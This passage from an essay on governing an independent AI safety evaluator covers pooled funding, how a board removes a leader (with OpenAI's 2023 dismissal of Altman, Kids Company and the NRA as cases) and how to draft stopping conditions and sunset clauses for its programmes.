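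Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) supports this with an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

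The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer. Choosing evaluators at random would suit AI less well because few teams have the right skills, though a fund could choose among several qualified ones.

AI companies have tried voluntary pooling on a small scale. In 2023, several developers and philanthropists created an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. Observer (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over the AI Safety Fund, which makes it a poor example of separation from the developers.

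A compulsory levy would raise more. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes, so a levy of 0.01% would raise $5 million from OpenAI alone, more than twice what all developers pay the example evaluator. The fund's managers would have great influence over every evaluator that relied on them, so they would need terms of office and conflict-of-interest rules. Developers would still control access to their models unless a law or contract gave the chosen evaluator a right of access.

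## Leadership failure and how a leader is removed

The example evaluator's chief executive skips the required second reviews but gains nothing by it, so conflict-of-interest rules do little about her. Five of the nine directors could vote to dismiss her tomorrow. OpenAI's directors used the same power to dismiss their chief executive in November 2023, but within five days they had agreed to take him back.

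### How leaders weaken oversight

A board gets most of its information from its chief executive. If she sets the agenda, presents the accounts and sits in on conversations with staff, she can keep bad news from the directors without lying. Directors who suspect this have trouble checking, because their questions soon get back to her.

Leaders can also gain influence over the people who supervise them. Wayne LaPierre ran the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights group, for more than three decades. Its board had 76 members, too many to supervise him closely. In 2019 the group's president, Oliver North, pressed for an outside review of its legal bills. LaPierre accused him of extortion, and North lost the presidency within days.

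Donors and staff may be more loyal to a founder than to the purpose. She then has no need to threaten the board, since everyone can see that money and people would leave with her. The organisation may even be unable to survive without her. This dependence is a good reason to prepare for her departure, but boards often avoid the subject because of it.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the whole group, so it could dismiss Sam Altman. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors with no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

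For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman. He later said under oath that he had been waiting until most directors were not obviously Altman's friends. At the independent directors' request, he collected his evidence in a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not question several colleagues he named in the document.

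On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. It said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving examples, and named Murati interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions reports of three more departures. Microsoft, the largest investor, had received no warning, but Nadella promised to keep working with "Mira and the team" (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

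Over the weekend the directors lost control of events. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors spoke briefly with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. California Insider reports that by Saturday Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a research team at Microsoft.

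On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the letter, in which the staff said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), although the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever signed too and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal (Fortune, 2023). He testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to save the company from destruction.

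The board had also angered staff by telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever attributed a remark like this to Toner. She had a legal point, since OpenAI's purpose was to benefit humanity and not to preserve itself, but the remark gave employees no reason to stay.

On Tuesday 21 November Altman negotiated his return while texting Microsoft's executives about who should sit on the new board. GeekWire reports that Nadella admitted at trial that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, though he said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his objections. That night the parties agreed on a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Microsoft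 gained a non-voting observer. Altman wrote to staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

### Poor preparation or too little power

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had rushed their decision, without holding a full inquiry, telling important partners in advance or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had not expected it to destabilise the company.

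WilmerHale also found that a loss of trust, not worries about product safety, led to the dismissal. The trial testimony makes the two harder to separate. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. A board with such doubts cannot supervise safety either, because it depends on the same person's reports.

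Musk's lawyers alleged, for example, that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it needed none. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid, assumed the allegation was true and testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever had described the episode in his document but later admitted he did not know whether the review had taken place. Altman denied being dishonest. WilmerHale's review does not settle the matter, because OpenAI published only a summary and the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

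The board may have lost because it prepared badly. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. So the board had chosen an interim leader who disagreed with the decision she was supposed to defend. Nadella could not get a specific reason either, and he called the board's handling "amateur city" in testimony reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

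The other explanation is that no preparation would have been enough. OpenAI's employees had shares to protect, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls staff and suppliers in this position "superstakeholders". Microsoft could offer the employees jobs, and Nadella was confident that it would keep its position in the technology if OpenAI collapsed. Atkins (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

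Poor preparation helps to explain why almost everyone signed, and Microsoft's offer explains why the signatures were decisive. If the directors had given examples and had a willing interim leader, they might have kept enough researchers to continue, but they would still have had to run a much smaller OpenAI with a hostile main supplier. An evaluator with 30 staff and no shares should find it easier to dismiss its leader, although a developer could afford to hire all 30.

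### Kids Company

Camila Batmanghelidjh founded Kids Company in London in 1996 to help vulnerable children, and she was its chief executive and main fundraiser. She won over ministers and celebrities, and the charity received more than £40 million of public money. It tried to help every child who came to it, so its spending grew with demand and it kept little in reserve. Alan Yentob, a senior BBC executive, chaired the trustees for its last 12 years.

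By summer 2015 Kids Company was running out of cash. The government agreed to pay £3 million towards a restructuring in which Batmanghelidjh would step down as chief executive. The money arrived on 30 July, just as news broke that police were investigating allegations of abuse at the charity. Donors withdrew their support, and the charity closed on 5 August. The police later found no evidence of a crime.

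The Official Receiver, who investigates failed companies, asked the High Court to ban Batmanghelidjh and the trustees from running companies. Mrs Justice Falk refused in February 2021. She did not think the trustees were unfit, and she found that the restructuring would probably have worked if nobody had made the unfounded allegations. A year later the Charity Commission found mismanagement, because the charity had repeatedly paid its workers and tax bills late. The Commission also criticised the risk of running a charity that size on such low reserves. Batmanghelidjh challenged the report in court before her death in 2024.

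These findings differ mainly because they address different questions. Trustees can be fit to run another company and still have run this one with too little money in reserve. Falk's view of the restructuring partly supports the trustees, but it also suggests that they began it too late. A charity with six months' money could have replaced its founder and survived a false allegation, but this one had to attempt both with almost nothing in the bank.

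### The National Rifle Association

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association (NRA) and four of its current and former leaders in August 2020. She accused the leaders of spending the NRA's money on themselves and their friends, and asked the court to dissolve the organisation. In January 2021 its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, took the NRA into bankruptcy without telling most of its directors. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy because its real purpose was to escape the New York case.

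Justice Joel Cohen refused to allow the dissolution of the NRA in March 2022. He wrote that the allegations described "greed, self-dealing, and lax financial oversight", but mainly harm to the NRA and its members, not to the public. Closing the NRA would have punished members who had done nothing wrong and interfered with their freedom to speak and organise. He let the claims against the leaders continue.

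LaPierre announced his resignation in January 2024, days before the trial. The jury found that he had cost the NRA $5.4 million, part of which he had already repaid, and that the NRA had failed to protect whistleblowers. Cohen later barred LaPierre from paid work at the NRA for ten years, but declined to appoint an outside monitor. The attorney general took more than three years to remove a leader whom the board had kept for decades.

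### Whether to remove the leader or end the organisation

If a competent successor with the same staff and money could serve the purpose, the board should remove the leader rather than close the organisation. Cohen's ruling supports this, and closure can harm the people an organisation serves, as it did the children who suddenly lost Kids Company's help. If the directors are part of the problem, they must be replaced too, or the new chief executive will answer to the people who protected the old one.

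Closure makes more sense when the work itself is harmful, or when nobody could run the organisation well enough to justify its cost. Disgust at a leader's conduct is poor evidence of either. A leader who says the organisation would not survive without her is also arguing, perhaps unintentionally, that it should close when she leaves. The board can easily test her claim by having somebody else run the organisation for a month while she is on holiday.

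### Removal rules for the example evaluator

The evaluator would adopt the rules below while it trusts its chief executive. Its board has nine directors, and the chief executive is not one of them. The outside charity that acts as guardian member appoints two of the directors and can replace up to three others in any 12 months.

| Text of the rule | What the words do |
|---|---|
| The chair shall be a director who has never worked for the corporation or a developer. | Keeps the agenda out of the chief executive's hands. |
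| Directors may serve at most nine years. The chief executive's appointment ends after five years unless the board votes to renew it. | Forces a decision about a leader whom nobody likes to question. |
| Any director may read any account or test record and question any employee in private. The board shall meet without the chief executive every quarter. | Makes private questions routine, so they don't reveal an inquiry. |
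| Anyone may report a concern about a leader to the chair or the guardian member, who shall reveal the person's name only to those who need it. | Gives staff two routes, in case one is too friendly with the leader. |
| The guardian member shall choose an outside investigator from three firms that the board approves each January. The investigator shall report within 45 days. | Stops either side from choosing an ally once a dispute has begun. |
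| A majority of the directors with no stake in the matter may suspend the chief executive on full pay for up to 60 days. She shall not discuss the case with staff or funders in that time. | Protects evidence and witnesses without treating her as guilty. |
| The board shall not dismiss her over a complaint until she has seen the evidence and had ten days to answer it. | Guarantees the hearing that Altman did not get. |
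| Each January the board shall name an interim leader who agrees in writing to serve. | Avoids appointing somebody who opposes the decision. |
| Within two hours of a suspension, the chair shall tell all staff who is in charge, what the investigator will examine and when the board will decide. | Reaches staff before rumours do. |
| If founders who share the leadership disagree for 14 days, the chair shall decide. If the board ties, the guardian member shall choose between two written proposals. | Breaks a deadlock. The guardian cannot split the difference, so each side has a reason to be moderate. |

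The chief executive's contract must allow the suspension, or she could claim that the evaluator breached it by suspending her. The tie-break belongs in the certificate of incorporation, because it lets an outsider make a board decision. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian to run a deadlocked corporation, but that would be slow and expensive for an evaluator of this size.

Sutskever and the independent directors feared that Altman would stop them if he learned of their plans, so they never heard his side. A paid suspension mostly solves this problem, because the board can copy the records first and hear the leader afterwards.

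### The first ten days after a complaint

An engineer tells the chair that the chief executive has released three reports without a second review, and has assured the board in writing that every report had one. The engineer supplies a copy of the review log, with three blank entries. The chair writes down the complaint and checks the original log. The entries are blank there too, which makes the complaint credible but does not prove it, because the reviewers may have forgotten to sign.

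On day two the chair informs the guardian member and asks every director about ties to the chief executive. One director is an old friend of the chief executive and steps aside, leaving eight. The guardian chooses the investigator on day three, and the investigator copies the log and the relevant emails.

The eight directors meet on day four. Suspending her takes five votes, and they should suspend her only if her presence could affect the inquiry. It could, because she manages the reviewers and can edit the log. That afternoon the chair gives her the allegations in writing, the interim leader takes over, and the chair speaks to the staff. He also calls the foundation that pays 44% of the budget, which should hear of the allegations from the evaluator first. Kids Company's donors learned of the allegations in that case from the news.

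On day five the interim leader tells the developers concerned that the three reports are under review, and has people who did not work on the reports repeat the checks. The interim leader does this regardless of what the chief executive did, because someone may be relying on a wrong result.

The investigator spends days six to nine interviewing the engineer, the reviewers and the chief executive. Suppose two reviewers remember checking their reports and have notes to prove it, while the third says the chief executive told him not to bother. On day ten the board receives a short interim account. The board should not dismiss her yet, since she has not seen all the evidence. It can extend the inquiry to her earlier reports, or bring her back under supervision if the third reviewer's story proves unreliable.

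If the investigator needs 100 hours at $600 an hour, and the chief executive's pay comes to $300,000 a year, the full 60 days would cost:

$60,000 + ($300,000 × 60 ÷ 365) ≈ $109,000

That is about 1.2% of the yearly budget. The $3 million reserve would cover four months of spending if every funder waited for the result.

Twenty employees might still sign a letter demanding her return. The chair should meet them and repeat the date of the decision, but the board should change course only if the letter contains new evidence. The board could lose staff by holding firm, but if it gave in, the next chief executive would learn that staff can end an inquiry.

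### When a faction uses the procedure

Someone can use a true complaint to seize control of the organisation. Suppose the chief scientist wants the evaluator to train a frontier model, the chief executive opposes it, and the chief scientist encourages the engineer to report the missing reviews. The board cannot ignore the evidence because of her motive, but it can bar anyone who brought the complaint, gave evidence or voted on it from leading the evaluator for a year, so that she does not benefit. OpenAI's board could not have appointed Murati under such a rule. In a small organisation the rule may exclude the best candidate, so the guardian should be able to waive it if it publishes its reasons.

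Factions can also change who makes the decision. Sutskever waited for a favourable majority. He also testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, after she published an article that he read as praising Anthropic. A chief executive under suspicion could likewise try to remove directors who ask questions. The evaluator should therefore freeze the board's membership and its removal rules from the day a complaint is made until it is decided.

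The freeze has to cover the guardian too, since it could otherwise replace three directors and so choose who judges the chief executive. But the directors may be too loyal to her to investigate. If they have not let the investigator start within seven days, the guardian should regain its power to replace them. A guardian trying to seize control could abuse this exception by calling an ordinary delay a refusal, so the evaluator should let the investigator, not the guardian, certify that the directors are blocking the work.

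## How to write a stopping condition

The example evaluator's removal process starts with a complaint about a leader. A programme that has stopped being useful may never prompt a complaint, because the people who know it best have spent years building it. Founders can prepare for this with a stopping condition, which names an event and the pause, removal, handover or closure that must follow.

### Why people carry on

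Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play the financial head of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10 million, and the rest were told that someone else had chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students whose own choice had failed gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited a failed choice gave it about $9 million. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, describe earlier research in which managers also put more money into an investment after bad results if they had made the first allocation themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Staw argued that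 people spend more on a failing choice to show that they were right to make it.

Later experiments have reproduced the result only in part. Michał Białek and two colleagues, in Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to the line that was doing well, whoever had chosen it. But Staw's students had to justify their first choice in writing, which may have tied them to it, and the replication left out this step. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the original. A board shouldn't assume that everyone who starts a programme will defend it to the end, but most programmes begin with a written justification to a funder, which may tie people to them in the same way.

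Other people also reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, told 602 people about someone who had to decide whether to finish a product after a competitor had launched a better one. Participants then chose how much of their own money to entrust to that person. They handed over 60% to someone who had continued and 47% to someone who had stopped. A chief executive who ends a failing programme may similarly lose her funders' trust. Publishing the stopping condition beforehand might reduce that loss, because she would be keeping her word by stopping, but the experiment did not test this.

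Fixing a stopping rule in advance seems to help more than better information does. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, describe experiments by Simonson and Staw in which people put less into a failing project if they had set minimum targets beforehand and agreed to change course if they missed them. Listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option made no difference. Judging people on how they decided rather than on results also seemed to work, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a record of replications, lists a failed attempt to repeat that finding. In later experiments on new products, which Pala and colleagues also describe, managers distorted new information to fit their earlier decision. The most effective remedies were fixing a stopping rule in advance and having a different person make the second decision.

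*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested whether changing the decision-maker reduces escalation, using 123 experienced staff at an engineering firm. In the scenario, the firm had spent $60,000 pursuing a sale that a competitor would probably win. Spending another $40,000 would give it a 20% chance of recovering $100,000, an average return of only $20,000. The study found conditional support for handing the decision to somebody new. Reassuring people that the first decision had been sensible did not reduce escalation.

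Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) argues that it can be rational to remove your own options when you can predict that your judgement will fail. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew block their own ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more doubtful about applying this argument to constitutions, because the people who write them are often binding others. Founders who write stopping conditions also bind future directors, who may know more than the founders did. A condition that forces those directors to stop and think is easier to justify than one that dictates what they must conclude.

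### The parts of a condition

A complete stopping condition has eight parts. The draft below deals with mission drift at the example evaluator. Its reviewer is the outside technical expert the guardian member can already afford to hire for ten days a year.

| Part | Text of the condition | What the words do |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | This condition applies when, in two successive quarters, more than 10% of staff time goes to projects that the reviewer cannot connect to the specific purpose. | Names something that an outsider can measure. |
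| Evidence | The reviewer shall use timesheets, contracts and finished work, and shall choose which projects to examine. | Stops managers from supplying only the flattering files. |
| Who decides | The directors who did not propose or approve those projects shall decide whether they serve the purpose. If there are fewer than three, the guardian member shall decide. | Separates the second decision from the first, as the experiments suggest. |
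| Deadline | They shall decide within 60 days of the reviewer's report. | Prevents a review that never ends. |
| Automatic interim step | Until then, the corporation shall not sign contracts or hire staff for such projects. | Takes effect without a vote. |
| Final action | Unless they find in writing that the projects serve the purpose, the corporation shall end them within six months. | Makes ending the work the default, so missing the deadline does not save it. |
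| Appeal | The head of a project or the guardian member may appeal within 14 days to an arbitrator whom the board and the guardian jointly chose in January. The arbitrator shall answer within 30 days, and the interim step shall stay in force. | Corrects mistakes without making an appeal a way to carry on. |
| Publication | Within 30 days of the final decision, the corporation shall publish what set off the condition, what it decided and why. It may omit information that would increase the risk of serious harm. | Lets funders and staff compare the decision with the rule. |

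The automatic step matters most when people are busy and the warning is ambiguous. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restarted its tests three days after the models had crashed a server. If a rule had required such tests to stay off until somebody outside the team had explained the crash, the staff could have kept them off without first agreeing that the crash was serious.

Pala and colleagues point out that fixing a stopping condition in advance can make it harder for people to diagnose the problem as it develops. The draft therefore limits the automatic step to new commitments and gives the directors 60 days to work out what has happened. They may find, for example, that the reviewer misunderstood a project.

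In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, recommends that an organisation racing to build advanced AI write down when it would stop and a plan for doing so. He adds that people who have spent a lot of time building something can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. He suggests moving effort from more capable models to more reliable ones, and does not expect a developer to send everyone home. The example evaluator also needs such a plan. If six people work on chatbot quality, they cost $1.8 million a year, and the contracts that pay for them will end with the work. The board should decide beforehand which safety projects could use those people and how long its reserve could pay them.

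### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Doctors who run a drug trial often believe in the treatment, and they may have spent years preparing to test it. Large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, usually several clinicians and a statistician, none of whom has a stake in the result. The committee compares the treatment groups during the trial, and the treating doctors normally do not see those comparisons. If the drug is clearly helping, clearly harming or very unlikely to show a benefit, the committee can recommend stopping the trial.

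In the late 1980s an American trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Many doctors already prescribed them because they believed the drugs prevented sudden death. The committee monitoring the trial found that more patients were dying on two of the drugs than on a placebo, and in 1989 the trial stopped giving them. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo, so the doctors' confidence would have been a poor guide to when to stop.

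A committee that looks at the data repeatedly is more likely to see an effect that isn't there. If a drug does nothing, one statistical test at the 5% level will give a false positive 5% of the time. If the committee runs that test five times as the data accumulate, and stops at the first positive result, it will be wrong about 14% of the time. Five tests on separate groups of patients would give at least one false positive about 23% of the time. The committee's error rate is lower because each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

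In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a way to keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%. Under their method, stopping a trial requires overwhelming evidence at first, and less as results come in from more patients. With five equally spaced looks, stopping at the first requires a result so extreme that chance alone would produce it about once in 200,000 trials. The threshold is just under 1% at the third look and about 4% at the last. A trial can still stop early if the effect is very large, but an early lucky streak will rarely be enough to stop it.

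Trials often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because more patients are harmed while a committee waits for certainty. Likewise, a single incident should be enough for the evaluator to pause work that may be dangerous, but it can wait for a second year's evidence before acting on a suspicion that the work has become pointless. Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to exaggerate the effect, because chance helped their results cross the stopping boundary. A figure that sets off one of the evaluator's triggers may also be unusually bad by chance, so the review should collect new data instead of arguing about the old.

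The example evaluator cannot copy a clinical trial's statistics exactly. A trial has hundreds of patients and a comparison group, but the evaluator is a single organisation, and nobody can observe what it would have done under other leaders.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that serious drift has a 10% chance of occurring in any year. A trigger catches 80% of cases, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without drift. In 1,000 such years, drift would occur in 100, and the trigger would catch 80 of them. It would also fire in 90 of the 900 healthy years. The chance that a firing means drift is:

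80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47%

If the board closed the evaluator every time this trigger fired, it would close a healthy organisation slightly more often than a drifting one. If the chance of drift were only 2% a year, the evaluator would be drifting in just 14% of the cases where the trigger fired.

Now suppose the evaluator adds a second trigger that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Both would fire in 64 of the 100 drifting years but in only 9 of the 900 healthy ones:

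64 ÷ (64 + 9) = 88%

This improvement depends on the triggers being independent. Suppose one measures the share of staff time spent on product testing and the other measures the share of income from developers. If the foundation delays a grant, staff on grant-funded projects may take leave and developers' share of income will rise, so both triggers could fire even though the evaluator's aims have not changed. If half of one trigger's false alarms coincide with the other's, both will fire in 45 healthy years instead of 9.

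| Rule | Drifting years caught | Healthy years with a false alarm | Chance that a firing means drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Either of two independent triggers | 96% | 19% | 36% |
| Both of two independent triggers | 64% | 1% | 88% |
| Both of two linked triggers | 64% | 5% | 59% |

Acting when either trigger fires catches nearly all drift but also raises many false alarms, so it suits responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as a review and a temporary halt to new contracts. Even halting all developers' contracts for 30 days would delay only about $185,000 of income. Replacing directors or handing over the work is much harder to reverse, and should wait until two triggers based on different kinds of evidence have both fired and a review has confirmed them. For instance, one trigger could use timesheets and the other interviews with the people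 who read the evaluator's reports.

Frequent reviews create the same difficulty as repeated looks at a trial. If each quarterly review has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in two years is:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

Staff should know this before the first alarm, or they will mistake it for a scandal. The drift condition reduces the problem by requiring two bad quarters in a row. Under the same assumptions, this lowers the chance of a false alarm in two years to about 6%. The real chance would be higher, because a project that takes up too much time in one quarter will often still be running in the next. Waiting for a second bad quarter also lets real drift continue for three more months.

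Nobody knows how often a trigger would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem in an organisation like this one. Before adopting a trigger, the board could test it against the past three years' records. A trigger that would have fired every quarter is too sensitive, and one that would have missed an episode everyone now regrets is not sensitive enough.

### Triggers for the example evaluator

The table applies the same structure to all five dangers. Each automatic step takes effect as soon as the trigger fires, and the final action follows the decision. The rules on evidence, appeal and publication are the same as in the drift condition.

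| Danger | Trigger and threshold | Who decides | Deadline | Automatic step, then final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | A developer holds up a finding for more than 90 days, or documents show that somebody who worked on a report had an undeclared tie to a developer. | Directors with no tie to that developer | 30 days | Replace the person, mark the report as under review and sign no new contract with the developer. Then correct or confirm the report, and end the contract or the person's role if the breach was serious. |
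| Leadership failure | Two reports in 12 months go out without a second review, or records contradict a written assurance to the board. | Directors with no stake in the matter | 60 days | Call in the outside investigator and repeat the reviews. Then clear the leader, supervise her or dismiss her. If the board does not decide, the guardian replaces up to three directors. |
| Mission drift | More than 10% of staff time in two successive quarters goes to work that the reviewer cannot connect to the purpose. | Directors who did not propose or approve the work | 60 days | Sign no new contracts for such work and hire nobody for it. Then end it within six months unless it serves the purpose. |
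| Harm done by its own work | Somebody uses the evaluator's tests or data in an attack, a developer uses them to make a model more dangerous, or a model causes serious harm that the evaluator had tested for and missed. | Directors who did not approve the work, after advice from two outside experts | 24 hours for the pause, 45 days for the decision | Withdraw the material where possible and halt similar work. Then repair the programme, end it or move it to a more secure organisation. |
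| Obsolescence | For two years running, no developer or government can name a decision that the programme's reports changed, or another body does the same tests as well for half the price. | The board, with the guardian's consent | Six months | Stop hiring for the programme. Then change its methods, hand it over or close it. If this is true of every programme, consider closing the evaluator. |

The purpose clause forbids work that is plainly outside the purpose, however little time it takes. The 10% threshold is for doubtful projects that could each be defended separately. When two of the 30 staff tested chatbots, they took up about 7% of staff time, below the threshold. Six would take up 20%, so product testing would have triggered the stopping condition in the second year, well before it occupied half the staff.

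Harm is difficult to trace to an evaluator's tests. Only a developer knows what it trained its models on, so the evaluator's contracts should forbid developers from training on its tests and require them to report any breach. Even a good test will miss some dangers, so a miss does not prove that the test was bad. But if people trusted an unsafe model because the evaluator approved it, the next approval could do more damage, so the evaluator should find out why the test failed before using it again.

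Obsolescence is the trigger most likely to mislead. People tend to be polite about free reports, so the condition depends on a particular decision rather than on praise. But a developer may behave more carefully because it knows that somebody will test its model. The programme could then look useless, because its reports may change nothing, even while it is working well. At the six-month review, reviewers could look for evidence of this effect, such as fixes that developers made just before a test.

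### Stopping unless somebody renews

These triggers let the evaluator carry on until one of them is met. A sunset clause instead ends an organisation or programme on a set date unless somebody renews it. It can end work that nobody would bother to defend, without anyone having to prove the work is failing.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for public agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Supporters hoped the laws would make agencies justify their existence regularly. Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and few important agencies closed.

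Texas has kept one of the most active systems. Most of its agencies come up for review about every 12 years. A commission of mostly legislators studies each one and makes recommendations, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. Over roughly four decades, Texas abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. It kept most of the others, often with changes to their powers or management, which suggests that sunset reviews change organisations more often than they end them. Some of the abolished agencies might have closed anyway, so these numbers do not show how much the deadline itself achieved.

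A deadline also gives power to anyone who can block the renewal. In 2017 several Texas agencies were approaching their end dates, including the medical board, which licenses the state's doctors. Hardly anyone had argued that Texas should stop licensing doctors. But Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, held back a bill that would have extended the agencies, to pressure the state House over unrelated bills on property tax and transgender people's use of public toilets. The governor had to call a special session, in which the legislature kept the agencies open.

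A sunset clause suits the example evaluator's programmes better than the whole organisation. Each programme could end after three years unless a simple majority of the directors who did not launch it votes to continue. If renewal required three quarters of the board, three of the nine directors could demand something in exchange for their votes. A review that took one employee three months would cost about $75,000, so the board could afford it for a large programme but should review a small one less extensively.

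An end date for the whole evaluator would make it harder to recruit staff and win long grants as the date approached. It could also remove the field's only independent tester of some danger because of a quarrel on the board. An end date makes more sense for an organisation with a single task, such as running one large study. Delaware law allows a corporation's certificate to limit its life to a set date. The evaluator is better off with its public review every three years and triggers that can take effect between reviews.

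### How a condition can fail

Managers can game a trigger once they know what it measures. The chief executive might rename chatbot testing "reliability research", or record some of the hours under another project. The reviewer can catch much of this by reading the finished work and talking to the people who did it. Managers may also treat 10% as an allowance and plan to use all of it. The board should make clear that staying below the threshold does not make a project lawful, and the guardian can still suspend a doubtful project even if it takes very little time.

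An opponent could set off a trigger on purpose. A developer expecting a harsh report might allege that one of the testers had an undeclared tie to a rival. If the allegation stopped the tests, the developer would have delayed the report. The conflict condition therefore requires documents, and its automatic step replaces the tester while the work continues. Similarly, if a shortage of money triggered closure, a funder could force closure by withholding a grant. Evaluators need to plan for running out of money, but a funder's decision to leave is weak evidence of whether the purpose is still worth serving.

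A stopping condition can also be too vague. If it applies when there are "serious concerns about leadership", the chief executive's supporters can deny that any concern is serious, and her opponents can invoke it repeatedly. Saunders lists warning signs that are easier to observe, such as leaders withholding important information from people or leaving bad decisions uncorrected. A board could turn the first into a trigger by counting how often a director asks for a document and does not receive it within a week. To test the wording, the board could give two outsiders the same file and ask each whether the condition applies. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. Even precise triggers will miss events that nobody foresaw, so the guardian still needs its general power to suspend a project.

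The hardest failure to prevent is the board waiving the condition just when complying starts to require sacrifices, as AI developers' promises to pause have shown. A board that adopted a condition by an ordinary vote can usually suspend it the same way. The evaluator should therefore put the procedure among the protected provisions of its certificate, which the board cannot change quickly or on its own. The numbers are more likely to need correction, so they belong in a policy that the board can tighten by itself but loosen only with the guardian's consent. No change should apply to a trigger that has already fired.

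Waiving the stopping condition will sometimes be right. For example, if the evaluator is halfway through testing a model that thousands of hospitals are about to use, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing. The guardian could allow a waiver of up to 30 days when stopping would risk serious harm, provided the guardian publishes the reason and the evaluator does not ask twice over the same event. Lost income would not count as a reason. The guardian is useful here because none of its decision-makers will lose a job if a programme ends.

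The guardian may still give in to pressure, so the evaluator can also copy its main conditions into its largest grant agreements. A funder could then withhold the next payment if the evaluator ignored a trigger, without having to show that the whole organisation had abandoned its purpose.

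## What happened when AI organisations' promises to stop were tested

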